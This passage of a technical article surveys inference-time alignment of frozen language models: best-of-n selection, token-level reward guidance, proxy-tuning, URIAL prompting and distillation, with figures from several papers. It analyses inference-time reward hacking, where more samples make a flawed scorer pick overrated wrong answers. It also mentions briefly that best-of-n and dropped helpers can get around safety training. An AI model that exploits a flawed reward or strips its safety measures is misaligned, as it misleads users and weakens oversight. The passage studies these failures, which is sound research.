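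The bound has one advantage over RLHF's KL penalty, which is that it holds for every prompt, while the penalty is only an average over training prompts. The formula also implies that best-of-n can multiply the probability of any response by at most n, so a falsehood that the model states 1% of the time can't exceed 4% at n = 4. Good answers are less protected. If the scorer ranks every wrong answer above the right one, the probability of a right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 with four samples and to 0.19 with 16, which a user would experience as forgetting.

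### When more samples make answers worse

Choosing the response with the highest score tends to favor responses that the scorer overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

Suppose a model answers correctly 70% of the time and makes an ordinary mistake 28% of the time. The other 2% of the time, it writes a wrong answer that the reward model scores above everything else. The system is right if none of the n samples is overrated and at least one is correct, which has probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.28ⁿ.

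| Samples (n) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 70 | 92 | 72 | 27 |

Four samples get rid of nearly all the ordinary mistakes. With 64, the set usually contains an overrated answer, and the system returns it.

Real reward models produce the same rise and fall. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found it with several models on GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it on the same test. Baldo and colleagues found the same weakness in training, where their reward model's scores kept rising while benchmark scores fell. But with best-of-n, a developer can undo the damage by lowering n.

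Khalaf and colleagues call the decline "inevitable", which overstates their theorem. They prove that, as n grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once, so it can keep rising if the reward is good enough. Similarly, the 2025 paper *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, though in RLHF it can do worse than a less accurate one.

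Several methods compensate for an imperfect scorer. Khalaf and colleagues look for the number of samples, n, at which true quality peaks, but this requires some responses with trustworthy scores. Huang, Block and colleagues accept or reject samples to limit the weight the system puts on improbable responses, and prove that extra samples then do no harm. *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the score of candidates that a predictor trained on typical responses flags as unusual, and its accuracy on GSM8K kept improving as n grew. The last two methods risk discarding a correct answer because it is unusual.

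### Best-of-n against trained models

Best-of-n satisfies preferences about as well as training does. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) compares it with a Llama 3 model trained by DPO and concludes that a reasonable number of samples can match the DPO model's expected win rate. In one set of runs, the win rate rose from 62.9% with one sample to 73.5% with 64, approaching the DPO model's rate but using many samples. The DPO model had trained on two of the three datasets, so the comparison on those two is unfair to best-of-n. The paper adds that selection can replace fine-tuning only when the preference judge is strong enough.

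Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, compared methods at equal KL divergence from a small PaLM 2 model. When the reward was the length of the response, best-of-n achieved a higher reward than RLHF with PPO. They used an upper bound for best-of-n's KL, so the comparison may understate its lead. But they treat KL as a stand-in for lost ability and don't test old abilities directly. KL was an unreliable guide to forgetting in the experiments described earlier, so these results are better evidence about preference than about what users lose.

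### Guiding each token

Best-of-n has to finish n responses before it can choose one. Mudgal and colleagues instead train a value function, V, which estimates the reward the frozen model would earn on average if it completed the response from a given point. The system then draws the next token z with a probability proportional to

ref(z) × exp( λ × V(text so far, z) ),

where λ sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose the frozen model gives "probably" a probability of 0.6 and "definitely" 0.4, and the values are 0.2 and 0.8 because raters like confidence. At λ = 2, the weights are 0.6 × exp(0.4) = 0.90 and 0.4 × exp(1.6) = 1.98, so the probability of "definitely" rises to 0.69. As with best-of-n, the guidance is only as honest as the reward behind it.

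Guiding single tokens barely improved helpfulness and harmlessness. A compromise between guiding tokens and choosing among complete responses did much better. The system samples several blocks of, say, 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest value and continues from there. For the length reward, six samples per block did about as well as choosing from 50 complete responses. For helpfulness and summaries, the block method still did worse than best-of-n. On complete responses, the value function scored the response people preferred higher in about 63% of pairs, against 71% for the reward model. Mudgal and colleagues think noisy training data is the likely reason.

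Ordinary reward models learn only from complete responses, so they can misjudge unfinished ones. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, therefore make the reward model itself a language model. The reward of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities that this second model gives its tokens, so every token has its own reward from the start. Training applies the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss to these totals. The next token's probability is then proportional to

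base(z) × reward model(z)^(1/β).

In a test on 300 prompts using a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, with GPT-4 as the judge, GenARM won 48.0% of comparisons with DPO and lost 45.1%. That is a difference of about nine prompts, so the two performed about equally well. ARGS, an earlier method that applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished responses, lost to DPO 70.7% of the time. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with 130.5 for a method that tries out continuations for every candidate token.

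A small reward model can also guide a large language model. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, GenARM closed more than 70% of the win-rate gap between a 70-billion-parameter SFT model and its DPO version. It also beat best-of-16 at every model size. But the frozen models in both experiments had already been through SFT, and freezing them did not restore anything they lost at that stage.

### Borrowing the tuning of a smaller model

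Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, avoid rewards at the point of use. They take a small model in two versions, before and after alignment training, and add the difference between them to the scores of a large frozen model at every token:

score = large model + small tuned model − small untuned model.

For example, suppose the large model scores a popular myth at 2.0 and the truth at 1.5. The untuned small model gives the same scores, and the tuned one gives 1.0 and 2.5. Tuning therefore changes the small model's scores by −1.0 for the myth and +1.0 for the truth, and adding these changes to the large model's scores gives 1.0 and 2.5. If these are the only options, the probability of the truth rises from 0.38 to 0.82.

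The table shows results (%) for Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. The two small models have 7 billion each. "Chat" is Meta's own aligned version.

| Test | Base | Proxy-tuned | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins on open-ended instructions | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic responses | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, true answers in free text | 60.0 | 92.3 | 85.8 |
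| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closes 88% of the gap between the base and chat models on average, but only 53% in arithmetic and more than 100% in free-text truthfulness on TruthfulQA. They suggest that proxy-tuning may preserve more knowledge than training the large model directly. The evidence for this is mixed. The proxy-tuned model's free-text answers were more truthful than the chat model's and almost as informative, but the chat model scored 9 points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test. TruthfulQA also covers only a small part of what a model knows.

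### Prompting with a few examples

The method that takes the least compute needs no second model. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, put three carefully written questions and answers before the user's question, along with general instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. This prompt, called URIAL, is 1,011 tokens long, and a developer can process it once and reuse the result.

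They had reason to expect this to work. When they fed a Llama 2 chat model's answers to its base model token by token, 77.7% of the tokens matched the base model's top prediction, and 92.2% were among its top three. The differences were mostly in words that set the tone, such as "Thank" and "However", and in refusals. This suggests that alignment mainly changes style, although a small share of tokens can change a great deal, as when a single "not" reverses the meaning of an answer.

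GPT-4 scored the factuality of the answers from 1 to 5. Mistral 7B scored 4.50 with URIAL and 4.29 in its official SFT version. Llama 2 70B scored 4.65 with URIAL and 4.54 after RLHF. The weaker Llama 2 7B scored slightly lower with URIAL (4.16) than after RLHF (4.26). In one example, Mistral with URIAL correctly answered that Facebook had renamed its company Meta, while the SFT version answered that the name had not changed. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues treat this as forgetting, but the SFT model may still store the fact and fail to produce it.

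The lead didn't carry over to other models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, which scores a first answer and a follow-up from 1 to 10.

| Model | URIAL, first answer | Aligned, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Aligned, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
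| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the aligned versions only on first answers, and only for two models that its inventors had also used. Its scores on follow-up questions are low partly because its prompt contains no examples of them. Adding some raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the aligned version's 7.73. Increasing the number of examples in the prompt helped only up to about 10 to 30.

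Some of URIAL's success also came from the settings used to pick tokens. With the same settings but no examples, a later Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

Prompting changes a model's answers without changing its weights. Bad examples can make the answers much worse, but only while they are in the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the answers among six example questions, Llama 3.1 8B's first-answer score fell from 7.81 to 2.13.

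### A system can lose ability that its model keeps

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) gives the clearest figures on these gains and losses. It adds a trained adapter to a model and lets the developer set the adapter's strength, λ, each time the model runs. The table shows scores (%) at two strengths.

| Model | λ | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 82.2 | 71.4 | 56.4 |
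| | 2 | 65.5 | 69.3 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 57.0 | 59.8 | 54.3 |
| | 2 | 54.7 | 60.0 | 61.1 |

The study's description of the loss of reasoning ability as slight is fair for Llama, but Qwen lost almost 17 points in arithmetic. This is an alignment tax in the usual sense, except that setting λ back to 0 removes it at once. An ordinary RLHF model has no such setting, though a developer who kept the earlier weights can go back to them.

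The gains in truthfulness should also be read with caution. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examines 15 methods on five frozen models with 1 to 70 billion weights. It lists several problems that can make such a method look better than it is, including overlap between training and test questions, a judge that favours a certain style, and the omission of simple baselines. It attributes one reversed result mainly to revised answers that were longer than the originals and had twice the token budget. None of the older comparisons above controls for all of these problems.

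### What frozen methods cost

The most obvious drawback is the extra computation. Best-of-16 writes 16 responses for each one it delivers. GenARM runs a second model for every token. If that model has 7 billion weights, it roughly doubles the work for a main model of the same size but adds only about a tenth for one with 70 billion. Training takes a large amount of computation once, whereas these methods need extra computation for every question. If a training run takes as much computation as writing 30 million responses, best-of-4, which writes three extra responses per question, uses more than training after 10 million questions, even if scoring takes no computation.

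Selection also can't return an answer that the model never writes. An answer with a probability of 0.01 appears in 16 samples only 1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15% of the time. An even chance of seeing it takes 69 samples, and a 95% chance takes 299, by which point a flawed scorer may be doing serious harm. Huang, Block and colleagues put a number on this combination. If the best answer has a probability of p and the scorer's typical error is e, then for any selection method there are cases in which the expected loss of quality is at least

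e / (4 × √p).

With p = 0.01 and e = 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.25. Better scoring reduces the loss, and so does training the model to give the good answer more often.

Choosing among sampled responses works especially poorly when the model consistently states the same falsehood. *Monitoring Decoding* (2025) gives an example in which the same invented number appears in sample after sample, so choosing a different one doesn't help. The paper's method instead checks partial responses and replaces suspect tokens.

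Token-level methods can move outputs further from what the frozen model usually writes than best-of-n can. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on arithmetic solutions that end with four hash marks and the answer. When it steered large frozen models that had never trained on this format, they used the format in more than 99.7% of their responses. This is useful, but best-of-n's cap on how much more likely a response can become doesn't apply, so a badly tuned small model could make a rare falsehood common.

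For some developers, the most serious drawback is that the alignment disappears when someone runs the weights alone. Llama 2 70B scored 4.96 out of 5 for safety with URIAL and 1.50 with a plain prompt. Without its two small helper models, the proxy-tuned model goes back to giving toxic responses on 67% of the test prompts. With best-of-n, anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the selector or substitute one that picks harmful answers. Beirami and colleagues note that other researchers have used best-of-n to get around safety training in this way. Safety training inside the weights isn't permanent either, since ten examples were enough to undo it in Llama 2, but removing it takes some effort.

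### Distilling the selected answers

To avoid the extra computation of sampling several answers, developers can train the model on the selected answers, so that a single response is about as good as the best of several. The developers of Llama 2 did this. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) describes BoNBoN, which fine-tunes a model to approximate the best-of-n distribution with one sample. Such training puts the alignment into the weights, so it no longer depends on a selector.

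Distillation also gives up the fixed distribution and its benefits. The KL bound still describes the target, but it no longer covers what the trained model does on other prompts. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* reports that training of this kind lowered reading and translation scores. The damage should be smaller than from SFT on other people's text, because the selected answers come from the model itself. Distillation also makes any flaw in the reward a permanent part of the model.

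### Choosing between them

Best-of-n suits questions where a program or a reliable scorer can check the answer and mistakes have serious consequences, such as in mathematics or code. A developer should start with a few samples and test true quality before adding more. When the scorer is a model of human preferences, keeping n small is the main safeguard against confident falsehoods.

Token-level guidance makes the most sense when the main model is too large to train, or when users want different things from it. Xu and colleagues train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and change the balance between them without retraining, and *UniARM* (2026) works towards a single reward model that covers several preferences. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5, whose weights are private, using only its five most probable tokens at each step. Prompting is good for trying out a base model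 on short, single questions, but Lin, Ravichander and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need training.

Training is better for services with heavy traffic, weights the developer plans to release, and behaviour the base model almost never produces. It also combines well with selection. Mudgal and colleagues applied their block-by-block method to a model that DPO had already moved about 2.5 nats from the original. With eight samples per block, the DPO model did about as well as the original model with 32, at the same total KL of about 5 nats.
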